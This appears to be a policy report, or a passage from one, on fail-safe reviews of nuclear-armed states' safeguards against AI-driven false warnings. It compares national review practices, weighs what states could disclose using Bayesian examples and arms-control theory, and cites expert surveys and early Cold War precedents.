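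Senator Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill would give Congress more information about individual AI systems than the other American proposals. Before deploying a high-consequence AI system, the Pentagon would have to send Congress a notice that summarises the tests, describes the main safeguards and identifies the people accountable for decisions. Legislators would therefore learn some of what a review finds while they could still object, although in extraordinary circumstances the notice could arrive up to 48 hours after deployment.

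### France

French and British officials think their routine checks make an American-style review unnecessary. In France, the rules on nuclear safety and security come under *contrôle gouvernemental* (governmental control), which has its own section of the Defence Code. Berghofer explains that France separates the chain that carries out nuclear orders from the chain that keeps the weapons secure.

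A special unit of the gendarmerie, France's military police, does some of the checking. The chief of staff does not control this unit, so its inspectors can report a fault without going through the officers who might be held responsible for it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), which summarises an October 2024 meeting in Paris, places the unit under the armed forces ministry in one passage and the interior ministry in another. Staff also report irregularities too small to count as incidents, and their superiors analyse whether these could start a dangerous chain of events.

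French members of parliament can question the armed forces minister and the chief of staff about governmental control, although the details are secret. French officials at the Paris meeting were surprised that other nuclear-armed states did not commonly allow this. This questioning gives France more outside scrutiny than most nuclear-armed states have, but it is a much weaker check than reading the inspectors' findings.

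The government has updated the rules. A presidential decree in February 2024 responded to the growing vulnerability of critical information systems, and another in April 2025 tightened control over subcontracting. Both subjects matter for AI, especially AI supplied by companies, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative does not report that either decree deals with AI itself.

French officials saw no immediate need for an independent review of their arsenal, or even for a review of their review mechanisms. They preferred to offer governmental control as a model for others, and believed that French practice had inspired the first American review. Their confidence may be justified for the dangers that governmental control mainly addresses, such as theft, accidents and use without the president's order. It is less clear whether anyone in the security chain checks whether warnings that reach the president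 are true, which is where AI could do the most harm.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's main body for checking its nuclear deterrent is the Strategic Systems Performance Assessment and Analysis Group, which is part of the Ministry of Defence. The fullest public description of it appears to be a 2016 blog post by John Gower, a retired rear admiral who oversaw the deterrent at the ministry. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) quotes his account. From late 2008 to late 2014, Gower was responsible for an annual report on the vulnerability of every system and process in the deterrent. He was confident that the group was thorough and "independent of policy imperatives". But the group worked for him, and he also oversaw the deterrent it was checking.

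The United States provides a second check by reviewing Britain's fail-safe arrangements every year under a 1958 defence agreement. American reviewers have the advantage of not depending on British officers for their careers, but they may still share some British blind spots because Britain's submarines carry American-made Trident missiles.

At a meeting in London in October 2024, British officials opposed an independent review on the American model. They accepted that outsiders could in theory "review the reviewers", but suspected this would be redundant. They said the United States had many nuclear weapon systems and no regular way to review them all, whereas Britain had one system and examined it continuously. The argument about regular review is strong, but the argument about having one system has weakened since then, because the government's 2025 defence review announced the return of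 nuclear weapons delivered by aircraft.

Parliament learns very little from either check. In 1992 a Safety Review Group published the Oxburgh report on the safety of British nuclear weapons, but Berghofer found no other public reference to the group's work. She also found only one parliamentary discussion of nuclear safety and security in recent years, a short exchange in the House of Lords on 6 March 2023.

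The parliamentary exchange recorded in Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) revealed little. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, asked whether Britain would carry out a review like the American one. Annabel Goldie, a defence minister, expressed "absolute confidence" in the deterrent but declined to say how the government checked it. She also noted that the last American review dated from 1991, so the United States did not carry them out regularly. One member suggested that such sensitive matters were better discussed in private.

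John Reid, another former defence secretary, said that human override had averted catastrophe several times and asked whether growing reliance on AI was eroding it. Goldie replied that Britain would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". She neither confirmed nor ruled out such use, and she did not address AI's influence on what a prime minister believes.

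Despite the secrecy, Parliament has examined the wider subject of AI in weapons. Su and colleagues cite a Lords inquiry, which reported in December 2023 that AI might threaten a state's ability to retaliate and make an adversary more likely to use nuclear weapons first. A similar committee could question ministers about a British AI risk review. At the London meeting, officials were "cautiously interested" in telling Parliament more.

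### China

China has not publicly identified a body that reviews its nuclear safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) describes an October 2024 workshop in Beijing with current and former Chinese officials and their American counterparts. They agreed that retired nuclear scientists, military officials and civilian defence officials could serve as reviewers, without any foreign inspection.

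The participants had trouble translating "fail-safe" into Chinese, and the choice of words could affect what a Chinese review covered. Of the four phrases they discussed, two refer to losing control of nuclear weapons, one to managing the consequences of nuclear weapons accidents, and one to unintentional nuclear use. None clearly includes a strike that a leader orders because of a false warning. Zhu Junwei, a Chinese analyst, has written a separate paper on the translations. The participants wanted a short definition in military language, which they thought political and military leaders would understand better than academic terms. If the review is to cover AI, that definition would have to mention mistaken use explicitly.

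A second Beijing workshop, in October 2025, made more progress on plans than on commitments. According to the *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), participants agreed that a review could succeed only if national leaders committed to conducting it and acting on the results. The three host organisations, one of them Chinese, agreed to keep promoting a review in China. NTI reports that the American delegation also met officials from the Foreign Ministry and the China Institute of Atomic Energy. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Pathways to Facilitate Global Fail-Safe* reports that it met officials from the Communist Party's International Department as well. The party's Central Military Commission, not any of these bodies, commands China's nuclear forces and would almost certainly have to approve any review.

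China may have a growing need for a review. If it intends to retaliate only after a nuclear attack has landed, a false warning is less dangerous, because its leaders can wait to see whether the attack is real. Su and colleagues report American claims that China is moving towards launching on warning, and quote a retired Chinese rocket force officer who said in 2020 that the country could retaliate before enemy weapons landed. They also cite Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai specialist in AI governance, who argues that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would make people doubt those systems' decisions in an emergency, a problem that a review would examine.

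### India

Indian participants in a February 2025 workshop in New Delhi generally accepted the value of independent reviews for auditing nuclear practices and technology, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). They were more open to such reviews than French or British officials. American participants explained that a fail-safe review differs from both a review of nuclear strategy and regular security checks because the reviewers have no part in daily operations. The summary does not specify who carries out India's regular checks or whether its parliament has any role in them.

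The Indian participants also argued that their country faced fewer day-to-day risks than the United States. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it can keep its forces on low alert and its warheads separate from its missiles. The participants added that disruptive technologies were at a different stage in South Asia, and that this should affect how often India held reviews and what they covered.

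Storing warheads separately from missiles is a good safeguard against a rogue crew, but India may be moving away from it. According to Su and colleagues, India now seals some Agni missiles in canisters, which allows crews to attach the warheads in advance. They also cite reports that India was negotiating to buy long-range warning radars from Russia. Better radars could prevent some false alarms, but together the two changes would make it easier for India to launch on warning. A review could examine their combined effect before it became routine.

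India's official position on AI has become clearer since October 2025, when Su and colleagues listed it among the states without one. In February 2026, the government acknowledged at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that AI in nuclear command and control "raises questions" and declared that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons (Permanent Mission of India, *Statement by India*, 2026). Indian analysts had already written about the subject. In a 2023 newspaper article, P. Menon urged the government to declare that it would not let AI launch nuclear weapons autonomously, and in 2025 Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat published a policy brief on AI in nuclear systems and the risk of escalation.

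The government also told the conference that it had developed a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence, based on five principles, including reliability, safety and transparency. This might give Indian reviewers a starting point that is not based on the American model. In its statement, the government did not say whether the framework applies to nuclear systems or who checks compliance with it.

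### Pakistan

In Pakistan, the Strategic Plans Division manages risks to nuclear weapons, while scientists under the National Command Authority manage risks to military nuclear material. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, participants in the May 2026 workshop noted that only a few people see the risks across the whole system from day to day. This limited view is a serious obstacle to an AI risk review, because an error can pass from one institution's software into another's decisions without either institution seeing the full path.

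Suitable reviewers would be hard to find in Pakistan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) summarises an earlier workshop at which American participants advised against using serving officials. People who run one part of an arsenal every day may not notice problems at the boundaries between parts. If only a handful of Pakistanis have ever seen the whole system, most suitable outsiders will be recently retired members of that group.

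A state could begin with a modular review, which the May 2026 participants described as a possible first step. Reviewers would choose a single technology or programme, work through crisis scenarios and have a red team attack it. If the exercise proved useful, the state could extend it to the whole system. Pakistan, for example, might start with one AI tool used in warning. This would require fewer people with broad access than a full review, and a disappointing result would embarrass fewer institutions.

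The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network has published commentaries on fail-safe reviews by two Pakistani experts, Adil Sultan and the Lahore-based analyst Syed Ali Zia Jaffery. In *Failsafe Reviews*, Jaffery argues that states need reviews for their own benefit, to find out whether their nuclear forces can cope with AI, cyber weapons and quantum computing. He imagines trusted national experts carrying out the reviews in secret, with each state deciding whether to publish anything. Officials took part in the 2026 workshop alongside private experts, whereas the Pakistani participants a year earlier were experts and former officials. The Pakistani government has not announced a review.

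### Russia, Israel and North Korea

The workshops have not reached these three states, although the European Leadership Network's *Nuclear failsafe review* names Moscow among the capitals its project was meant to influence. The campaign has had at least one prominent Russian supporter, former foreign minister Igor Ivanov, who joined Sam Nunn, Des Browne and others in February 2023 in calling on every nuclear-armed state to conduct a review.

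Russia has people who could carry out a review. The defence ministry's 12th Main Directorate looks after the country's warheads, and Russian weapons laboratories have decades of experience. Outsiders do not know whether anyone independent of the armed forces checks the warning and command systems.

Accounts of Russia's position on AI differ. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, concluded that all five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT stressed human oversight of nuclear decisions, though they might not mean the same thing by it. Su and colleagues later found no clear official Russian position, but found broad agreement among Russian experts that people should remain central. The accounts probably differ because Saltini drew on confidential discussions among experts and a survey of Russian writing, as well as official sources. The Russian government could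 still decide not to keep people central.

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. It could review them in secret, and may already do so, but announcing a review would amount to admitting that the weapons exist. A secret review could make an accident less likely but could hardly serve as a public confidence-building measure.

North Korea is the most worrying case. Its September 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces and calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a machine. Either way, a false report that Kim's headquarters was under attack could be enough to start a nuclear war, and a North Korean official seems unlikely to volunteer to investigate how that might happen. Participants in the second Beijing workshop suggested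 that whichever country had closer relations with a given state should lead discussions with it, which for North Korea would presumably mean China. They also warned against approaching states outside the NPT in a way that seemed to recognise them as equals of the five nuclear-weapon states.

### Reviews without a legislature or a free press

A critic could object that a review is independent only if someone outside the government can protect the reviewers and ask later what happened to their advice. American legislators can do this, at least in private, but nobody outside the leadership can in China or North Korea. The retired scientists and officers proposed as reviewers in Beijing would have no job to lose, but they might still depend on the state for their pensions and their freedom to travel or publish, which would give them good reason to report no problems.

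The contrast with democracies is real but easy to exaggerate. British ministers tell Parliament almost nothing about their assessment group. NTI and Berghofer disagree about whether Congress has heard the results of the second American review, and a free press has not uncovered those results.

The usual reply is that an internal review still reduces risk, and Soviet history supports this. The Soviet Union had neither a free press nor a legislature that could challenge the military, yet its programmers corrected the Oko software after the false alarm of 1983. The repair made Americans safer years before they learned of the incident. But Petrov, who had rejected the alarm, was reprimanded for not keeping his log properly. He later said that rewarding him would have embarrassed the people responsible for the system. His treatment may have discouraged other officers from reporting faults. At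 the Pakistani workshops, American participants stressed that staff must be able to raise concerns without punishment. That doesn't strictly require a law or a parliament, but a leader would have to promise it and staff would have to believe the promise.

Authoritarian leaders also have stronger reasons to investigate some dangers than others. They fear mutiny, so they will want reviewers to look hard for ways a commander could use a weapon without permission. Inadvertent use is a more awkward subject, because reviewers would have to consider that the leader might believe a false report or make a bad decision. A review in such a state could examine locks and codes thoroughly but ignore the risk that an AI-written summary misleads the leader.

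Narrow technical work would suffer less from this problem. Reviewers can report that a tool accepted nine false missile tracks out of 100 without criticising anyone's judgement. A government can also use rivalry between its own institutions, for example by asking weapons scientists to test the missile force's software, and neither method requires a parliament.

An internal review could still increase the risk if it approved a tool without testing it properly, because warning crews, like the West Point cadets, may give more weight to software they believe is well tested.

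Even an honest internal review may do little to reassure rivals. In March 2025 Pakistani participants asked how a state could prove to others that it had completed a review if all the results remained secret. The Americans replied that each government could decide for itself what to share, which did not answer the question. The Pakistanis thought safeguards would be credible only if states agreed on measures together.

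## What a state could disclose and whether it would reassure others

A state that has finished a review could announce only that it happened, or go as far as publishing some of the findings. The table lists seven steps of disclosure, starting with the least revealing. A state could stop at any of them or skip some, for example by sharing a lesson without naming its reviewers.

| Disclosure | What another state learns | What an attacker learns | What outsiders could check |
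|---|---|---|---|
| A review took place | Leaders thought the subject worth some effort | Almost nothing | Little beyond a law or a budget entry |
| Mandate and reviewers | Whether the review covered AI and early warning, and whether outsiders took part | Whom to spy on or blackmail | The text of the mandate and the reviewers' careers |
| Method | How hard the reviewers looked for faults | Which attacks nobody tested | Whether such a method could find serious faults |
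| General principles | What the state considers acceptable | Very little | Whether later purchases and statements fit the principles |
| Lessons without system details | A fault to look for at home | A hint that the state uses a certain kind of tool | Whether their own systems have the same fault |
| Test tools | A way to test its own systems | What the tests miss | How well the tools work |
| Selected findings | How well a particular safeguard works | Possibly a weakness to exploit | Almost nothing without access to the system |

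Items lower in the table are generally more dangerous for the state to disclose, but they do not provide correspondingly better evidence. A finding that operators caught 97 of 100 false reports would greatly reassure a rival that believed it, but the rival could not check it without entering the warning centre. The mandate, the reviewers' names and the method are safer to publish and easier to judge. From these, foreign experts can tell whether the reviewers had authority to examine early warning, whether any of them understood AI, and whether anyone tried to fool the software.

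Governments have so far stayed near the top of the table. Even for the second American fail-safe review, little beyond the mandate is public.

A government may also need an AI company's permission to disclose. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that states have strategic reasons to hide the data and models they use in security work, while AI companies have commercial and contractual reasons not to disclose failures. A government's contract for a commercial model might not allow it to share lessons about that model. The government could avoid this by including the right to share them in the original contract.

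### One lesson in two versions

Suppose a review finds that an AI classifier, a program that separates missiles from harmless objects in sensor data, became less accurate after a sensor upgrade. The secret version of this invented lesson might be:

> In March, engineers replaced the infrared detectors on two satellites. The launch classifier then began to mistake sunlit clouds over the northern ocean for missile plumes, and false reports rose from 2 to 11 a month. In tests on 400 recorded launches, it also missed 14 that it had previously detected, mostly small solid-fuel missiles seen at a low angle. The new detectors record brightness on a finer scale than the ones that supplied the training data. Crews identified the false reports by checking radar, but nobody noticed the missed launches for 19 days. Engineers have retrained the classifier.

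The shareable version would be shorter:

> An AI classifier became less accurate after an upgrade to the sensor that supplied its data. The sensor had passed its own tests, but nobody had tested it together with the classifier. Operators noticed the extra false reports but not the real events that the classifier had begun to miss. After any change to a sensor, engineers should run recorded events through the whole system and check for both kinds of error before crews rely on it.

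The second version keeps the cause and the remedy but leaves out the satellites, dates, error rates and missile type. Another state could act on it immediately by running old recordings through its own upgraded system.

The 14 missed launches are the most sensitive detail, because an attacker would like to know which missiles the system cannot detect. A fault that causes false alarms is much less useful to a rival, because exploiting it would make the other side think it was under attack, and the rival would be the target of the response. States may therefore find it easier to share lessons about false alarms than about missed launches. The main exception would be a third party that wanted to start a war between the two states, since it could trigger a false alarm to do so.

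Even the shareable version reveals that the state has used AI on sensor data, and a rival that knew when new satellites were launched might guess which system had the problem. The state could wait a few years before sharing the lesson. Several states could also pool their lessons without identifying the sources, but then nobody would learn which state had been careful enough to find the fault.

The lesson above is invented, but its advice is sound. A government could just as easily make up a plausible lesson, so a rival that receives one learns little about the sender's own systems.

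### Sharing the tests

In the 2023 tabletop exercise by Wehsener and colleagues, players advised the leader of a country in a fictional crisis. They soon worried that adversaries had tested their AI badly, or had skipped tests to get it into service. Sharing test tools could ease this worry. Governments that used the same tests would mean the same thing by an error rate, and better testing would make nuclear war by mistake less likely. But the tools could also help an adversary build a better system, and Wehsener and colleagues call deciding how much to share a "tightrope".

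Technical experts in the exercise thought states could agree on standards and benchmarks without revealing sensitive methods. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in 2026 that some standards and testing practices for these technologies are already public because the technologies have commercial origins. An agreement can refer to these public standards and practices more easily than to a classified programme.

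Test questions are harder to share than test procedures. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* warns that developers game benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data. If a state released all the difficult sensor readings it uses for testing, new software might soon pass without being any better at recognising missiles. The state could instead publish a few sample readings with instructions for producing a similar set, and keep the rest secret.

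Participants also suggested "zero-knowledge" reviews of AI algorithms. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a state could prove that a model had scored 99 percent on an agreed test while keeping the model's weights secret. The proof would not show that the warning centre was using that model, or would still be using it after the next update.

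### What an announcement is worth

A disclosure should reassure a rival to the extent that careful states make it more often than careless ones. If 100 of 200 states were careful with AI in their nuclear systems and the other 100 were careless, an observer who knew nothing else about a state would put the chance that it is careful at 50 percent.

Suppose that 100 of 200 states are careful and an observer cannot tell which. An announcement takes little effort and makes any government look responsible, so suppose that 80 careful states and 60 careless ones announce a review. An announcement then raises the observer's estimate that a state is careful from 50 percent to only 57 percent (80 of 140). Publishing the method and the reviewers' names is more demanding. If 50 careful states and 10 careless ones do so, publication raises the estimate to 83 percent (50 of 60).

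| What the observer sees | Careful states | Careless states | Chance that the state is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| No announcement | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Method and reviewers published | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Method and reviewers not published | 50 | 90 | 36% |

Announcing a review without publishing anything can even do harm. If only states that have announced a review go on to publish, 30 careful states and 50 careless ones will have announced a review but published nothing. An observer should then lower the estimated chance that any one of these states is careful to 38 percent. The first governments to publish would therefore make the others look worse, including some that had done careful work in secret.

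An observer interpreting a state's silence should allow for how secretive that state usually is. Among states that keep nearly all military matters secret, careful ones might publish their reviews 5 percent of the time and careless ones 1 percent. An observer who initially saw a 50 percent chance that such a state was careful would lower that estimate only to 49 percent if it published nothing. Beijing's silence about nuclear safeguards is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than the same silence from a more open government would be.

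A suspicious rival will remain suspicious after disclosure. If it initially puts the chance that a state is careful at 10 percent, an announcement raises that estimate to 13 percent, and publishing the method and reviewers raises it to 36 percent. Disclosure also cannot improve every state's reputation at once. In the example, the estimate rises to 83 percent for 60 states and falls to 36 percent for 140, so the average stays at 50 percent. The average would rise only if the reviews made some careless states careful.

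### Jaffery's case for reviews

In a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Syed Ali Zia Jaffery gives three reasons why reviews could build confidence. The first is that a state can act alone. The United States did not have to win the trust of any ally or adversary before its two reviews, and Jaffery thinks holding them signalled responsibility. China could hold one without suspecting an American plot to contain it, and doing so would somewhat ease American worries about Chinese secrecy.

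Jaffery's second reason is that a review shows a state how well its nuclear forces can cope with new technologies. Where rivals have no dialogue, a review might also calm their fears about how those technologies interact with nuclear weapons. The third reason is that nuclear-armed states could publish their reviews to show states without nuclear weapons that they understood the new risks and were not complacent. Jaffery adds that there are few alternatives, because arms control has eroded and governments have little interest in new confidence-building measures.

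The first reason persuasively explains why a review is easy to begin, but a step that any government can easily take is weak evidence that a particular government is careful, as the 57 percent in the example shows. The second reason is strong for the state that holds the review, but its rivals benefit only if they learn something about the results. The third depends on publication, which Jaffery would leave to each state. Reviews kept entirely secret would do little for countries without nuclear weapons, some of which have other objections to the idea.

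### Transparency against security

States have often refused to share information that would reassure their rivals. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. A state must reveal enough to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but the same information may help a rival attack.

Their model has two states, one that might secretly build weapons and one that watches it. An attempt to build them costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability *τ*. The agreement saves both sides the cost of an arms race or war, and *S* is the total saving. *G* is what the first state would gain from having the new weapons. If future gains count almost as much as present ones, an agreement can hold without inspections only when

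[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the most that the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. For example, if *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1, the watching state needs at least a 22 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If spies and satellites give it only a 10 percent chance, the first state must accept inspections or there will be no deal. But inspectors may also learn where its forces are weak. If they learn enough, the watching state will do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it knows, so no level of openness will make a deal possible.

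Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three cases that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

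A fail-safe review avoids part of this problem because it sets no limit that a state could secretly break, and the state chooses what to release. Still, Coe and Vaynman include voluntary reports among the ways a state can become more transparent, because readers may infer things the state did not mean to disclose. Secrecy also carries a risk, as the Iraqi case shows. Iraq had a reason for secrecy unrelated to forbidden weapons, and other governments were never reassured.

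*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the theory to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Agreements work best for technology that is separate from a state's other systems, and AI in NC3 is a poor candidate because it is part of larger systems that a state wants to protect. The paper makes an exception for artificial superintelligence, because a treaty on it would be so valuable that states would probably risk revealing some secrets. Preventing a mistaken nuclear war might justify a similar risk, at least if a state disclosed only something as limited as its review's method.

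AI may also let a careful reader infer more from what a state discloses. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines how AI and advanced satellites could affect the trade-off, and criticises other research for looking almost entirely at the benefits for transparency. A rival could use AI to compare a harmless-looking lesson with satellite launch dates, job advertisements and procurement notices, and perhaps identify the system it concerns. Before releasing anything, a state could have its own red team try the same thing.

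### Reasons to wait, or to stay frightening

States rarely restrict a weapon before at least one of them has it. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019, revised May 2026) attributes this to secrecy. A leading state hides its work so that others cannot copy it, but when its rivals do the same, it cannot tell how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually in service or close to it. Only an unusually far-sighted state with reason to think its lead will be short will want early limits. Canfil tests this explanation on weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and on data about such early agreements since 1850.

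A government that believes it leads in AI for missile warning might refuse to disclose anything for the same reason. Perry World House cites another Canfil article, *The Opacity Trap* (2026), on the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new. A review limits a state less than the restrictions Canfil studied, because the state can keep developing whatever it likes. The argument therefore better explains why governments would withhold lessons and test tools than why they would refuse to hold a review. Perry World House also thinks observers often overstate such obstacles, since armed forces adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it.

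Some governments may also not want to reassure anyone. A former senior American official at the 2023 tabletop exercise said that "stability comes from confidence", but a leader who makes nuclear threats benefits from a rival's fear. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a state might automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable. A state's threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe because carrying them out would invite its own destruction. A leader who hands the launch to a machine is less able to back down.

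*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this on the British public and members of Parliament. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch decision, and in the other an AI system launches automatically.

| Respondents | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
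|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes: 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024, with milder wording | Yes | No significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | Yes: support for defying the threat was about 9 points lower |

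The public found automated threats more credible, but the politicians did not. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain about a machine, or may have thought it would be easier to justify backing down. The 2026 article reports that automated threats were more credible without mentioning this difference between the two groups.

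A government that relies on threats to launch nuclear weapons automatically has a reason to avoid a review that would confirm human control, because it would weaken those threats. It could even use disclosure to frighten its rivals. In Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario, the threat works partly because British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has switched the system on. However, explicit nuclear threats, whether automated or not, made the public more hostile to Russia and more willing to raise military spending than a vague warning did. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation. Their findings help explain why a few states might never disclose a reassuring review, but have little bearing on whether other states should.

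### Exposure and staged reports

Critics of publication mainly fear that it would show enemies where to attack. The usual answer is to repair a fault before disclosing it, as software companies do when they ask researchers to delay publishing a flaw until a fix is ready. This works less well for AI, because models trained on similar data often share weaknesses, and a state might repair one classifier while the same fault remains in another. Reviewers would need to check related systems before publishing a finding, and should keep a weakness secret if nobody knows how to fix it. The risk of exposure is a good reason to withhold most detailed findings, but not the review's mandate or a broad account of its method.

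Governments could also stage a review by appointing loyal reviewers, choosing easy tests and publishing a polished report. In the earlier example, if careless states learned to do this and published 40 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, publication would raise the observer's estimate only to 56 percent, about the same as an announcement alone. Some claims would also be almost impossible to test. In the 2023 exercise, some players proposed treating their AI tools as demonstrations and telling the adversary that the tools were still in development, which the adversary could hardly have confirmed.

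A state can make its report harder to fake. It could choose reviewers with reputations to lose and let them publish their disagreements. It could announce the tests before running them, or admit to a failure that a careless government would hide. It could also point to changes that outsiders can see, as when the US Navy fitted coded locks to its submarines.

Rivals can also check a public report against secret intelligence, as governments between the world wars did with limits on warships. A state that publishes a false account of its reviewers or tests therefore risks discovery even if it never lets in a foreign inspector. Espionage would be less useful for checking what happens inside an AI model. The possibility of staging limits the value of disclosure as evidence but does not eliminate it, and it weakens a bare statement of success much more than a detailed account of method.

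### False assurance and bad news

A successful review could encourage a state to use more AI. Officials who wanted a new tool could cite the reviewers' approval, and crews might trust the tool more than they should. Foreign leaders might also worry less. Unlike the public, the British politicians in Schwartz and Horowitz did not think automated launch made an accident significantly more likely, possibly because they assumed a state would test such a system first. A well-publicised review could strengthen that assumption even if the reviewers had never examined automated launch.

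Reviewers could limit this danger by approving a tool only for a particular use and a fixed period, and by listing the uses they rejected. An approval might cover one version of a missile classifier for 12 months, with radar data kept separate, and lapse if engineers changed the sensor. Publishing such conditions would make it more embarrassing for a government to ignore them, though it would not stop a determined one. The danger exists even when a review is secret, because the state's own officials will know the result, so it is mainly a reason to make reviews stricter rather than to withhold them.

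Disclosing a bad result could alarm rivals. If a state admitted that its warning system sometimes reported missiles that were not there, rivals would have reason to fear a mistaken strike. They might put their own forces on higher alert, which would make the next false alarm more dangerous. But the fault would have endangered them even if they had not known about it, and knowing would help them avoid adding to the danger, for instance by giving notice of rocket launches or postponing an exercise near the border. A government would do best to disclose such a fault in calm times, in private at first, and together with the repair.

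Sharing even one lesson could confirm rivals' suspicions that the state uses AI at all, which might alarm them. In September 2022, *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) asked professional forecasters whether the United States and China would put neural networks into NC3 by 2028, and whether this would be public by 2038. The median estimate that both would happen was 20 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. One forecaster gave a 70 percent chance that China would use neural networks, but only a 15 percent chance that the public would find out if it did, which implies about a 60 percent chance of hidden use.

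Su and colleagues warn that fear of being left behind may push a state to add more AI to its nuclear forces, or to adopt a policy of launching on warning. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a "race to the bottom" in which states skip tests because they expect others to deploy first. A state that reveals it uses AI could speed up that race, so it would be wise to reveal how it tested the AI as well. News that the testing had lasted a year, for example, might slow the race down.

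### How experts rate the measures

Specialists have compared reviews with other ways to reduce nuclear risk, but few have done so quantitatively. The 2023 study by Wehsener and colleagues, which the US State Department sponsored, drew on interviews, panel discussions and the tabletop exercise. Its appendix sorts 12 confidence-building measures into four groups and orders versions of each measure by how much effort and international collaboration they involve. The table gives one example from each group.

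| Group | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI in weapons | An official rules out an AI system for automatic retaliation | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement |
| Safety standards | An official promises internal testing standards for nuclear systems | Countries agree on standards and allow inspections |
| Crisis communication | An ambassador messages a foreign counterpart after an AI incident | Leaders talk on a hotline that links several states |
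| Education and sharing | A ministry briefs its staff on AI | Officials and researchers from several countries meet regularly |

Disclosing a review would fall mostly under safety standards, towards the easier end of the study's scale. One suggestion in that group is simply to acknowledge that AI systems can break and that nobody should treat them as permanently reliable. The study scores how demanding each measure is, but not how much it would reduce the risk of war.

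*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives numerical estimates for fail-safe reviews. The study surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, in two rounds a month apart. The median participant spent nine hours on the surveys. Experts estimated a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and superforecasters estimated 1 percent. Participants then estimated how six policies would change that risk. The table gives the median answers for the two they liked best.

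| Policy, if all nuclear-armed states took part | Group | Reduction in risk | Chance of adoption | Chance with $500 million in funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews | Experts | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| | Superforecasters | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| Crisis communications network | Experts | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| | Superforecasters | 15% | 10% | 18% |

An expert who gave the median answers would expect reviews in every nuclear-armed state to lower the risk from 5 percent to 4 percent, and a superforecaster who did so would expect a drop from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. These are informed guesses, and very few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The question covered reviews of accidental and inadvertent use in general, not AI in particular, and it did not separate the benefit of fixing faults from the benefit of telling other states about them.

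The groups differed most clearly in their estimates for funding. The experts thought $500 million would double the chance that every nuclear-armed state adopted reviews. The superforecasters thought it would raise that chance only from 7 to 10 percent, so they evidently did not think lack of money was the main obstacle.

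## What past exchanges of safety lessons achieved

Forecasters can only guess what reviews would achieve, but rival states have exchanged nuclear safety ideas since the 1960s. Those exchanges show what governments were willing to share and how often they kept sharing after their next dispute.

### An idea in public and a promise on paper

President John F. Kennedy decided in June 1962 to put coded locks on American nuclear weapons in Europe. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) covered every weapon in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. A Soviet officer who could fire without permission endangered Americans too, so the administration wanted Moscow to consider such locks. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech at the University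 of Michigan. According to some accounts, American scientists also discussed them with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings.

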